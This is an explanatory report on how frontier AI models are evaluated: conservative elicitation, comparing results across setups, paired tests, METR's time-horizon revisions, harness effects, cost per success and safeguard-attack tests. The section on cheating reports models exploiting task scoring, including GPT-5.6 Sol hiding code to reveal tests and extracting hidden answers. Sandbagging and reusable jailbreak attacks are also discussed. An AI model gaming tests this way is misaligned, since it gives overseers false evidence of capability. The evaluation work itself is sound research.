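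OpenAI's study made several such assumptions. It assumed an attacker with millions of dollars, good data, and training methods as strong as OpenAI's own, although the biology tests were meant to show how much a novice could gain. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have. Taylor and colleagues similarly call their assumption that a model can sandbag without visibly reasoning about it "likely over-conservative" for the systems of the time.

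A conservative test setup is more informative when the model fails than when it succeeds. If a model fails even when every assumption favors the attacker, it will probably fail under milder assumptions too, which strengthens the claim that it lacks the capability. If it succeeds, the developer has learned only that some extreme attacker might succeed. Withholding the model for that reason could deprive many people of something useful while stopping almost no attackers. Testers can learn more by relaxing the assumptions one at a time. If the model stops succeeding when the budget falls from $5 million to $500,000, the developer should respond differently than if it still succeeds with only a laptop.

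Even if few people would exceed all three levels, the risk can still be a concern. If 8,000 people would try to misuse a model, one can be expected to exceed all three, and one person may be enough when the threat is a biological weapon.

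## When can a new result be compared with an earlier published one?

Two results are comparable when the difference between them reflects the models and not the way the testers ran them. Results from modest settings can meet this condition and show that one model does better than another, even though they are poor evidence of the most either model can do. For example, if a small token budget lowers an old model's score and a new model's score by ten points each, the gap between the scores is still correct.

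Standard settings make it easier to compare a new result with an earlier one. A plain prompt, a simple harness and a fixed token limit involve few choices, so another team can copy them from a published description, whereas a custom harness may contain months of adjustments that nobody wrote down. Results from standard settings also depend less on the testers' skill. If one team is much better than another at drawing out a model's abilities, the difference between their results partly reflects that skill. Finally, testers tend to put most of their effort into the newest model. If they spend two weeks improving its prompts and compare its score with an old model's score from a single day's work, the new model's lead partly reflects the extra effort.

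A new result can be compared with a published one only if testers use the settings of the published test. Even two modest setups can give quite different scores. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, allowing repeated answers without feedback raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam from about 24% to 33%. An elaborate harness doesn't prevent comparison if both models ran in it.

### Which settings have to match

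*Best Practice* is guidance for outside evaluators, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It distinguishes how a model generates its answers, which covers prompts and settings such as reasoning effort, from how testers evaluate those answers, which covers the marking criteria and the grader. The evaluation should always be the same for both results. If one grader accepts a half-finished exploit and another doesn't, the scores differ even when the answers are identical.

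The network treats comparability as "more or less important depending on what evaluators are trying to learn". A tester who wants to know whether a particular prompt works better with one model than another has to keep everything except the model the same, including the prompt and settings. A tester who wants to know what each model can do may need different prompts, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a good one.

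The network built on NIST AI 800-2, draft practices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST opened the draft for public comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's four principles for designing a test are comparability, external validity (resemblance to real use), cost control and performance optimisation, which is NIST's term for elicitation. These principles can conflict. Optimising performance for each model separately leads to different settings, and cost control may rule out retesting the old model.

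Two results may not be comparable if their prompts match only in meaning. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models and found that AI agents often coped with broken tools but failed when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. Testers who write a new version of an old prompt have therefore changed the setup.

The network wrote its guidance mainly for automatically scored question-and-answer tests. It left agent tests to other guidance, although it considers many of its practices applicable to them. For agents, OpenAI recommends that a controlled comparison keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one shared harness or a fixed set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. A set lets each model run in a harness that suits it, and choosing the set in advance stops testers from picking whichever harness gives the result they hoped for.

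METR works roughly this way. It has mostly used two harnesses: ReAct, a simple loop, and Triframe, in which copies of the model propose several possible actions and other copies rate them. To test whether this choice lowered models' performance, METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code as well as ReAct, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex as well as Triframe. Neither commercial harness made a statistically significant difference. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code outperformed ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex outperformed Triframe in 14.5%.

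METR's comparison did not find an effect anywhere near as large as the increase from 5% to 71% that a new harness produced on CyberSecEval 2, so the effect of a harness mismatch has to be checked for each test. METR's estimates are also imprecise enough that its comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

Careful elicitation can make a comparison harder. Like METR's 2024 guidelines, the network's guidance keeps practice tasks separate from the real test, and as a rule of thumb it reserves 20% to 30% of the tasks for the final score. For the developer with 100 hacking tasks in the earlier example, that leaves 20 to 30. The published score of 40 covers all 100, so the developer would need the old model's results on the reserved tasks alone. With fewer tasks, the standard error of a score near 40%, a measure of its typical random error, also rises from about 5 points to between 9 and 11.

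### Two models, two setups

In that example, the model solved 40 of the 100 tasks with one attempt and a small budget, and 52 with a larger budget and a better harness. Suppose the developer's new model solves 44 under the old setup and 60 under the new one.

| | Old setup | New setup | Gain from the setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| New model | 44 | 60 | 16 |
| Gain from the model | 4 | 8 | |

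The developer changed both the model and the setup, so the rise in score from 40 to 60 does not measure the effect of the new model alone. An announcement of the rise would be accurate, but most people would take it to mean that the new model is 50% better than the old one. If we change the setup first, it adds 12 points and the model then adds 8. If we change the model first, it adds 4 points and the setup then adds 16. The setup accounts for most of the rise in either order. Averaging the two orders assigns 14 points to the setup and 6 to the model.

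The split depends on the order because the new model gains 4 points more from the new setup than the old model does, which statisticians call an interaction. Neither order is the correct one. To measure how much better the new model is, we have to compare the two models' scores within one column. The new model scores 4 points higher under the old setup and 8 points higher under the new one.

If the developer had published only the 40 and the 60, readers could not have worked out these figures. The old model might have scored 60 under the new setup, in which case the new model would be no better, or 65, in which case it would be worse.

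The gap between 4 and 8 also shows that measured progress depends on the settings, even when both models are tested under the same ones. A small budget cuts off the longest tasks, which may be the ones that only the better model can finish, so it can shrink the difference between two models. A very generous setup can also shrink it if both models solve nearly everything. Both columns are fair comparisons, but each applies only to the settings used.

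### Could the rise from 52 to 60 be luck?

Even a comparison within one column could reflect chance. The simplest check treats 52 and 60 as two unrelated results, as if each model had faced its own random sample of 100 tasks. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 100 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.070

or about 7 points. The 95% interval for the 8-point gain runs from roughly −6 to 22, so on this calculation the new model might be worse than the old one.

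But the two models attempted the *same* tasks, and we can use that. Suppose their results line up as follows.

| | New model solved it | New model failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model solved it** | 50 | 2 |
| **Old model failed** | 10 | 38 |

On 88 tasks the models had the same result. Some of those tasks are easy and some are hard, which adds a lot of variation to each score but none to the difference between them. A paired test removes this variation by looking at the difference on each task: +1 for the 10 tasks that only the new model solved, −1 for the 2 that only the old model solved, and 0 for the rest. The standard error becomes

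√((12/100 − 0.08²) / 100) ≈ 0.034

or about 3.4 points, half the earlier figure. The interval now runs from about 1 to 15, which excludes zero.

The models' results differ on only 12 tasks, so the approximation behind the interval may be inaccurate, and an exact calculation is a useful check. If the models were equally good, each of the 12 tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, would then happen about 3.9% of the time. This is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that the new model is better.

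The two totals alone would not have supported this conclusion. If the new model had solved 18 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 10 that the old one solved, the scores would still be 52 and 60, but the standard error would be about 5.2 points and the interval would include zero. A paired test therefore needs the earlier results for each task, which published reports often leave out.

Under the old setup, the evidence for an improvement is weaker. If the new model solved 7 tasks that the earlier model failed, and failed 3 that the earlier model solved, its 4-point lead has a standard error of about 3.1 and could easily be luck. The developer also has no good grounds for saying that the new model benefits more from the new setup, because that claim depends on the difference between two uncertain gains.

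A significance test also cannot correct for different settings. The rise from 40 to 60 would be clearly significant, even with the unpaired calculation, because the 20-point difference is real. But the test does not show whether the model or the setup caused it.

The test also doesn't settle which tasks a claim covers. NIST AI 800-3, a publication on evaluation statistics announced in NIST's *New Report*, separates accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. The paired interval above treats the 100 tasks as a sample, so it concerns the wider population. If the developer cares only about these 100 tasks, the remaining uncertainty comes from models succeeding on one run and failing on the next, and the developer can reduce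 it by running each task several times. Repeated runs also reduce uncertainty about the wider population, but only up to a point, because they add no new tasks.

The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. If all 10 of the new model's extra successes involve the same kind of flaw in a web server, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. METR accounts for this by resampling whole families of similar tasks.

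### METR's time horizon and its change of setup

METR's time horizon is the best-documented attempt to keep results comparable as models and tests change. Like the horizon that AISI and Irregular estimated for hacking, it is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* draws mostly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, so a horizon of two hours does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours.

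METR runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a human, the predicted chance of success is

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at 4 hours and β at 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

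In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original setup with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which AISI developed. New models' scores could not be compared directly with those on the old chart, so METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 older models under the new setup. The table shows seven of them.

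| Model | Original estimate (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's in the original version and 1.5 times in version 1.1. Dividing Opus 4.5's figure from version 1.1 by GPT-5's from the original gives 2.3, which is higher than the ratio within either version. The two GPT-4 models looked clearly different in the original version but look almost the same in version 1.1.

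Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated pace of progress increased. The time horizon of the best models had doubled about every 165 days since 2023 according to the original version, and about every 131 days according to version 1.1. METR suspects that the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The two trends also use overlapping but not identical sets of models, which may contribute to the difference.

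The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both trends use the same estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest.

METR also tried to separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks. It ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect, and three of those models on the new tasks in both. For o3, these runs provide actual scores for the four-score table.

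| o3's time horizon | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

Moving to Inspect lowered o3's estimate by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Changing the tasks raised the estimate under both the old software and Inspect. METR concluded that most of the overall change came from the tasks and from random variation between runs, and relatively little from the software.

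When METR compared results task by task with a paired test, o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher in Vivaria than in Inspect, while the other three models showed no significant difference. o3's scores differed significantly even though its 95% intervals on the old tasks overlapped heavily, at 49 to 171 minutes in Vivaria and 39 to 150 in Inspect. METR took the results as evidence that o3 and GPT-4o were somewhat sensitive to the harness and prompts that came with each piece of software.

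Some older models were difficult or impossible to retest because they were no longer publicly available or would have needed substantial changes to the harness before they could use tools. METR tested two OpenAI models, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks but with the old software, before OpenAI withdrew them. The change of software therefore cannot explain the 35% fall in the estimate for that version of GPT-4.

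### Corrections after version 1.1

The figures in the table above were out of date within weeks. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The old method included a penalty that made every curve a little too flat. For a strong model, which succeeds on most short tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty had inflated the horizon. METR (2026) explained later that month that the correction lowered recent models' estimates by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The estimates changed without any model running new tasks, so one copied from a February article is not strictly comparable with one taken from METR's site in April, even though both are labelled 1.1.

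Better performance on easy tasks can also lower a model's 50% time horizon. When METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no easy tasks failed, the fitted curve could be steeper, so it fell to 50% at a shorter task length. The horizon at 80% reliability nearly doubled, to more than two hours. A difference between two models' 50% horizons can therefore come partly from failures on easy tasks.

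These choices matter more now because the best models are almost too capable for the tests to measure. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and in May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Version 1.1 was still current in early September. The uncertainty was already wide in January, when METR (2026) stressed that its estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 had an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Much of that uncertainty comes from which tasks the suite contains, so two models tested on the same tasks can be compared more precisely than their separate intervals suggest.

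### When a model cheats on the test

How cheating is treated is part of the scoring, and it can affect a time horizon more than any of the changes described so far. GPT-5.4's horizon was initially estimated at about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting the task or its scoring, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. Opus 4.6, then the leading model in METR's results, had a horizon of about 12 hours, so the exclusion moved GPT-5.4 from slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 to half its horizon. Both models' estimates are uncertain, which makes the ranking less certain than these figures suggest.

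The problem was much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
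|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

Only the first figure follows METR's standard method, so it is the one to compare with earlier models' results. It is nearly double GPT-5.4's 6 hours, but its interval includes 6 hours, and METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so it in effect tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a different set of tasks from the one used for earlier models.

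Counting every attempt to cheat as a failure can also distort comparisons, even when testers apply the rule identically to every model, because a model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly gets no credit for it. If a new model is more capable than an old one but cheats more, its score may not rise. METR believes that the wording of the tasks and the harness's prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so two teams with the same scoring rule could still get different horizons.

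### Mismatches that are easy to miss

Two tests can differ even when they have the same name, model and stated budget. The model may have changed while keeping its name, as Claude Mythos Preview did. If the developer in the example reruns its old model a year later and gets 45 instead of 40, an update to the model could be the reason.

The company that runs the model for the tester can also affect the results. The network warns that providers may serve the same model with different abilities, for example by limiting how much text it can take in or storing its weights less precisely to save memory. This is a particular risk for evaluators who host a model themselves. If they retest an old model in a degraded state and compare it with a new one running properly, they will overstate the improvement.

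Graders change too, and an error rate that seems tolerable within one test can distort a comparison between two. If a grader rejects 12% of right answers, as McFadyen and colleagues' grader did on Humanity's Last Exam, a model that gets 50 questions right scores 44. With a grader that accepts every right answer, the same model scores 50, even though it hasn't improved. Evaluators who kept the old answers can avoid this by marking them again with the new grader, without rerunning the model. That doesn't work if the model received feedback from the grader during the run, because a different grader would have changed what the model did next.

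Using the same scoring code does not guarantee equal treatment. When METR compared harnesses, its scoring code disqualified some correct answers from Claude Code and Codex because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR found the problem by reading transcripts from tasks where those harnesses had done unusually badly, and it rescored the affected runs. Without that check, METR could have mistaken a formatting difference for a difference in ability.

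Dropping a few tasks can change a result. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and an evaluator worried about leaked answers might sensibly leave them out. For most models, this changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, METR found that it cut the estimate by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from five AI research tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine. An evaluator who tested another model only on the private tasks, and compared the result with Opus 4.6's published estimate of just under 12 hours, would credit Opus 4.6 for tasks the other model never attempted.

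Before HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark for attacks on models' safeguards, researchers also had no common rule for how much text a model should produce before a grader judged whether an attack had worked. A model may open with a warning and give the harmful instructions only later, so cutting the reply short can make a successful attack look like a failure. HarmBench found that this setting alone could greatly change the measured success rate, and it used the same setting for every model.

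Evaluators can catch some of these mismatches by trying to reproduce an earlier result before they test anything new. The network recommends doing a small trial run to check that scores are broadly consistent with published ones, then investigating any large discrepancy. However, a small trial can miss many mismatches. Even with all 100 hacking tasks, the difference between two runs of the same model could have a standard error of up to about 7 points, so a score of 45 where the published one was 40 would not show that anything had changed. Similar scores don't prove that the setups match either, because the effects of a weaker version of the model and a more lenient grader can cancel out.

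## What if the strongest test and the comparable test are different tests?

A fixed test setup keeps results comparable from one model to the next, but it may limit newer models more than older ones. The June 2026 study of inference compute found that newer models often make better use of large budgets. Suppose a developer tests one model a year on the same hacking tasks, always with a limit of 1 million tokens per task, and the scores are 20%, 30% and 33%. The third model may have gained only 3 points because it ran out of tokens, rather than because progress slowed. If it scores 60% with a limit of 50 million, the higher score is a better guide to what an attacker could do. But the developer can't compare that score with the earlier ones, because nobody knows what the first two models would have scored with 50 million tokens.

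Scoring rules can cause the same conflict. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities, it counted refusals as successes. This precaution makes sense for showing that a model lacks an ability, but it can distort comparisons between models. If an old model and a new model each solve 50 of 100 tasks, but the old one refuses 5 others and the new one refuses 20, they score 55 and 70. The new model then looks much more capable although it solved no more tasks.

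### Three kinds of claim

In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI recommends choosing the harness to suit the claim, and it distinguishes three kinds.

| Claim | Harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| *Capability under strong elicitation:* the model can do a type of task when the setup draws out its best credible performance | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have | Harness and tools, elicitation methods, tokens, cost and time, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for that user |
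| *Controlled comparison:* one model outperforms another under a shared setup | One shared harness or a fixed set of standard ones, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | Tasks, tools, scoring, harness, budget, token efficiency and known limitations |
| *Safeguard robustness:* the safeguards withstand a certain kind of attack | A setup designed to produce the strongest credible attack from the type of attacker in question | The behaviour and safeguards under test, the attack strategy, the harness and the effort allowed |

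If testers optimise the setup separately for each model and then compare the scores, OpenAI wants them to label the result as a comparison of whole systems or of strong elicitation. If a score is still rising at the largest budget tested, they should present it as performance under that harness and budget, not as the model's limit.

In a safeguard test, simple prompting may miss an attack that a skilled attacker would find, while an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the risk. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a single attack that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, and they built a custom harness to strengthen the attack. Without that harness, the test might have supported only a claim about less determined attackers.

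OpenAI's scheme leaves out propensity tests, which OpenAI says need more research. The scheme also doesn't settle what to do when a developer needs to know both whether a new model is dangerous and whether it is more dangerous than the last one.

### Whose harness?

OpenAI asks evaluators to use Codex, its coding agent, as a "common floor" when they test the capabilities of OpenAI models. They can add a stronger harness, but they should at least run a baseline in software that people are likely to use. This makes evaluators less likely to miss an ability because they used a bare interface. It also makes results for successive OpenAI models easier to compare, provided Codex hasn't changed much in between.

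Comparisons with rivals are harder. OpenAI suggests that Codex CLI, its open-source command-line tool, could also serve as a shared harness for coding agents from different developers. Anyone can inspect it, and every model would get the same tools. But developers tend to build their harnesses and models to work together. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for instance, states that these models perform best only with the message format used in their training. A rival's model may have learned different conventions, and could do worse in Codex CLI without being less capable.

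Suppose developers A and B each have a model and a harness, and someone tests every combination.

| | A's harness | B's harness |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 60 | 50 |
| B's model | 48 | 58 |

Developer A's model leads developer B's by 12 points in A's harness and trails it by 8 in B's. If each model runs in its own developer's harness, A's model leads by 2. An evaluator who adopted A's harness as the standard would exaggerate that lead. If the tasks measured hacking ability, the evaluator would also make B's model look safer than it is.

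METR compared harnesses and found no significant advantage for Codex or Claude Code, but it ran each model only in its own developer's product, so the results don't show how Claude would do in Codex. Testing every model in every harness would show this, but four models and four harnesses would need 16 sets of runs instead of 4. A small fixed set of standard harnesses is a reasonable compromise. OpenAI thinks a harness built for each task and system would be ideal for elicitation but is impractical for now.

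### Running both setups and re-testing older models

The easiest remedy is usually to test the new model under both the old setup and the improved one. If the improved setup allows 100 million tokens per task and the old one allows 2.5 million, running the old one as well adds at most 2.5% to the token budget. The score from the old setup can be compared with earlier published results, while the score from the improved setup supports claims about what an attacker could do. But the developer can then publicise whichever score is more convenient, such as the low one for regulators and the high one for customers. The developer can prevent this by deciding in advance which score will determine what protections the model gets.

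Both scores are for the new model, so they don't show how much better it is than its predecessor under the improved setup. Measuring that requires re-testing the older model, as METR did when it changed its tasks and software. Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of FrontierCyber, its benchmark of attacks on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. On Irregular's simulated network attacks, Astra scored 100% and Sol 94%. Re-testing can't reveal a difference between models if the tasks are too easy to measure it.

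Re-testing the old model can double the cost of an evaluation, and the comparison is fair only if testers put as much effort into eliciting the old model's abilities as the new one's. Testers can't re-test a model that its developer has withdrawn. If each new model is compared only with the one before it, estimating the long-term trend means adding up the separate gains, and their errors accumulate. If each gain has a standard error of 3 points and the errors are independent, the sum of four gains has a standard error of about 6 points (3 × √4).

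A correction can sometimes replace a full re-test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the agent with an earlier model, deep research, on a test in several languages. OpenAI had made the grader stricter since testing deep research. It left the old scores unchanged but stated that the new grader would lower them by about 3% in each language. This takes much less work than re-testing every model, but a correction measured on one model may be wrong for another that makes different mistakes.

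### Plotting the score against the budget

If the old and improved setups differ only in budget, testers can get both results from the same runs by plotting the success rate at every budget up to the maximum, as McFadyen and colleagues did.

| | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 38% | 40% |
| New model | 28% | 45% | 65% |

A series fixed at 1 million tokens would show a slight decline, while at 100 million the new model leads by 25 points. Someone who has only a third model's published score at 1 million tokens can still compare it with the first column.

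The main expense is failed runs, which may use the whole budget. An unsolved task can therefore use 100 times as many tokens with a limit of 100 million as with a limit of 1 million. The curve also shows only the effect of changing the budget, so a new harness needs another set of runs. If two models' curves cross, neither model is better at every budget. A safety rule such as "extra protections above 50%" then has to specify the budget at which it applies.

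### Cost per success

A success rate doesn't show how much an attacker would have to spend. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of one correct answer as

*v* = *C* / *R*

where *C* is the expected cost of an attempt and *R* is its chance of success. If attempts are independent, a success takes 1/*R* attempts on average, and each costs *C*. By this measure, the model with the lower success rate can be the cheaper threat.

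| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 40% | 10% |
| Cost per attempt | $80 | $5 |
| Average attempts per success | 2.5 | 10 |
| Expected cost per success | $200 | $50 |
| Chance of at least one success with $200 | 64% | 98.5% |

An attacker with $200 can pay for two attempts with Model A or 40 with Model B. Real models also differ widely in price. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found open-weight models much cheaper to run than the older closed models they matched at hacking.

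The order can reverse if failed attempts attract attention. Suppose defenders have a 20% chance of locking the attacker out for good after each failure. The chance of eventually getting in is then *R* / (*R* + 0.2(1 − *R*)), which is 77% for Model A and 36% for Model B. Model B is the bigger worry when attackers can search stolen software in private, but Model A is the bigger worry when they are trying to enter a monitored network.

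Evaluators can calculate cost per success from records they usually already have, but the figure is easy to misread because an average success rate can include tasks that the model never solves, however often it retries. Erol and colleagues therefore calculate the cost separately for each problem, and it is infinite when the model has no chance of success. But a test with no successes doesn't prove that the model has no chance. After 100 failures at $80 each, the true success rate could still be about 3%, so a success might cost as little as $2,700 on average.

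Prices also change. Erol and colleagues found that the lowest cost of solving complex quantitative problems roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. Reporting tokens as well as dollars lets readers apply current prices. Irregular avoided the problem in its comparison by assuming the same price per token for both models, and found that Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than Sol's.

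An attacker wouldn't always choose the setup with the highest success rate. If a better harness raises Model A's success rate from 40% to 50% but doubles the cost of an attempt to $160, the cost per success rises from $200 to $320. Erol and colleagues found that common ways of using more compute on each answer, such as taking a majority vote among several answers, rarely justified their cost. An attacker with little money might prefer the plain setup, while an attacker who expects only a few chances would pay for the better harness.

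### When models outgrow a test set

None of these remedies helps much once models get nearly everything right. OpenAI had this problem with its Standard set, which tests whether models comply with requests for disallowed content, such as hateful material or advice on committing crimes. ChatGPT agent scored 100% in six of the eight categories. In the agent's July 2025 system card, OpenAI introduced a harder set, Production Benchmarks, made up of conversations that resemble real use and usually have several turns.

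Results for two older models show weaknesses that the Standard set did not detect. In the violent crime category, OpenAI reported that o4-mini and GPT-4o both scored 100% on the Standard set, but 84.5% and 63.3%, respectively, on Production Benchmarks.

OpenAI preserved some continuity. It published results on both sets in three documents over three weeks, ending with the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) in August. It used the same measure for both, the share of responses that a grading model did not judge unsafe, and ran older models such as o3 on the new set. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published in November, omitted the Standard set but still compared the new models with GPT-5 on Production Benchmarks.

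However, nobody can convert the earlier Standard scores into Production scores, because a perfect Standard score corresponded to Production scores of both 84.5% and 63.3%. A model with only Standard results therefore cannot be compared with models in the new series.

The new scores are also harder to relate to ordinary use, because OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled poorly. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 74.7% on harassment in this set, whereas OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates from a sample of real conversations that about 99.95% of the later model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy. The models differ, but most of that gap must come from the choice of conversations.

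Choosing cases this way can favour new models, too. Suppose an old and a new model each mishandle 5% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made entirely of the old model's failures, the old model would score close to zero and the new one about 95%, even though they are equally safe. OpenAI drew on more than one model's failures, which probably makes the new model's advantage much smaller but doesn't remove it. Outsiders can't easily estimate how large the advantage is. The programmer Willison complained in November 2025 that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about what Production Benchmarks test beyond the names of the categories.

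The replacement has not provided a stable series either. On threatening hate speech, o4-mini scored 79.5% in the gpt-oss card and 72.4% in the GPT-5 card, published two days later. OpenAI warns that scores for live models may vary slightly because it tests their latest versions, but a 7-point difference is not slight. OpenAI later changed the categories, and by September 2026 its measure also covered the actions a model takes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable unless they are repeated in the new tables. Readers can compare the models within each card, but it would be a mistake to copy scores from several cards into one chart.

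Some of the changes were worth the loss of comparability with earlier results. The 2025 additions included a mental health category, in which an August version of GPT-5 Instant scored 25.1% and an October version scored 94.4%. If OpenAI had frozen the test set in July to keep results comparable, it would have missed that difference.

Another option is to keep a test's format and replace its contents. *GPT-6 Astra*, by noze, lists scores for Astra of 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, and 39.0% on an edition dated June to August 2026. Dated editions make it harder to confuse results from different versions, but testers still need to run older models on the new edition to tell whether it is more difficult.

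### Fixed attacks on safeguards

For safeguards, the comparable test is a fixed set of attacks that testers run against every model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports such a test, which FAR.AI ran on four models in July 2026. FAR.AI estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a reusable attack, meaning one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as hacking. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every field tested, and finding a reusable attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no reusable attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

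This separates the two weaker models from the two stronger ones but can't rank the stronger pair. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that already exist. Passing is only a minimum standard, because real attackers can try attacks outside the set and learn from their failures. FAR.AI found that expertise multiplied the number of reusable attacks by about ten for some models.

A fixed set also becomes less informative with age, because developers can train their models to resist attacks they know about. It is also harder for the models that testers targeted when creating the attacks. OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse than Astra on its fixed set because it had generated the prompts to defeat earlier models. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to produce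 training data.

OpenAI also uses attackers that adapt to a model's answers, and it counts the defence as successful only if the model resists every attempt. If the attempts are independent, a model that resists 99% of single attempts has a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row, while one that resists 99.9% has a 90% chance. The two models would score almost the same on a test with one attempt per request.

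Adaptive attacks are closer to what a determined attacker would do, but they make comparison harder because each model faces different attacks. A lower score may mean that the model is weaker or that its attacker was better at finding weaknesses. Evaluators who want both a ranking and a realistic test can run a fixed set of attacks on every model, then give skilled attackers the same budget to attack each one.

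### Which test should come first?

There is a good case for putting comparison first. Standard tests are easier to repeat, and small organisations can afford them, whereas testers who aim for strong elicitation can never be sure they have tried hard enough. Comparable results also reveal trends, which give governments warning of abilities that models don't yet have, and someone choosing between two products needs to know which has the better safeguards. Even some arguments for release are comparative, such as OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss would add little to what other open-weight models could already do.

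When a developer is deciding whether to release a model without extra protections, though, strong elicitation should come first. A fair comparison can show that a new model is only slightly more capable than the old one, but this is reassuring only if someone has tested the old one thoroughly. A developer can often restore comparability later by re-testing an older model, but it can't recall published weights after discovering that its standard test missed a dangerous ability.

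A developer with limited money can run the old setup first because it is cheap. If the new model reaches the level of concern under the old setup, and its successes are genuine, the developer already knows that the model needs protections. Otherwise, the developer should spend the remaining money on eliciting the new model's abilities before re-testing the old model. In the earlier example, the new model solved 44 of the 100 hacking tasks under the old setup and 60 under the improved one. The rule required extra protections at 50, so the new model needed them regardless of how many tasks its predecessor would have solved under the improved setup.

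## What must a report disclose for readers to check its claims?

A developer that has run both a standard test and a strong one can tell which result supports which claim, but readers know only what the developer publishes. If a system card gives a score of 60% and nothing else, they don't know how large the budget was, how many attempts the model had or whether its safeguards were on, so they can't repeat the test or compare the score with another.

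### What each omission hides

| Fact | Mistake that leaving it out permits |
|---|---|
| Exact version tested, and whether it is the one released | Attributing the result to a model that nobody tested |
| Safeguards on or off | Taking refusals for inability, or assuming that any member of the public could get the same help |
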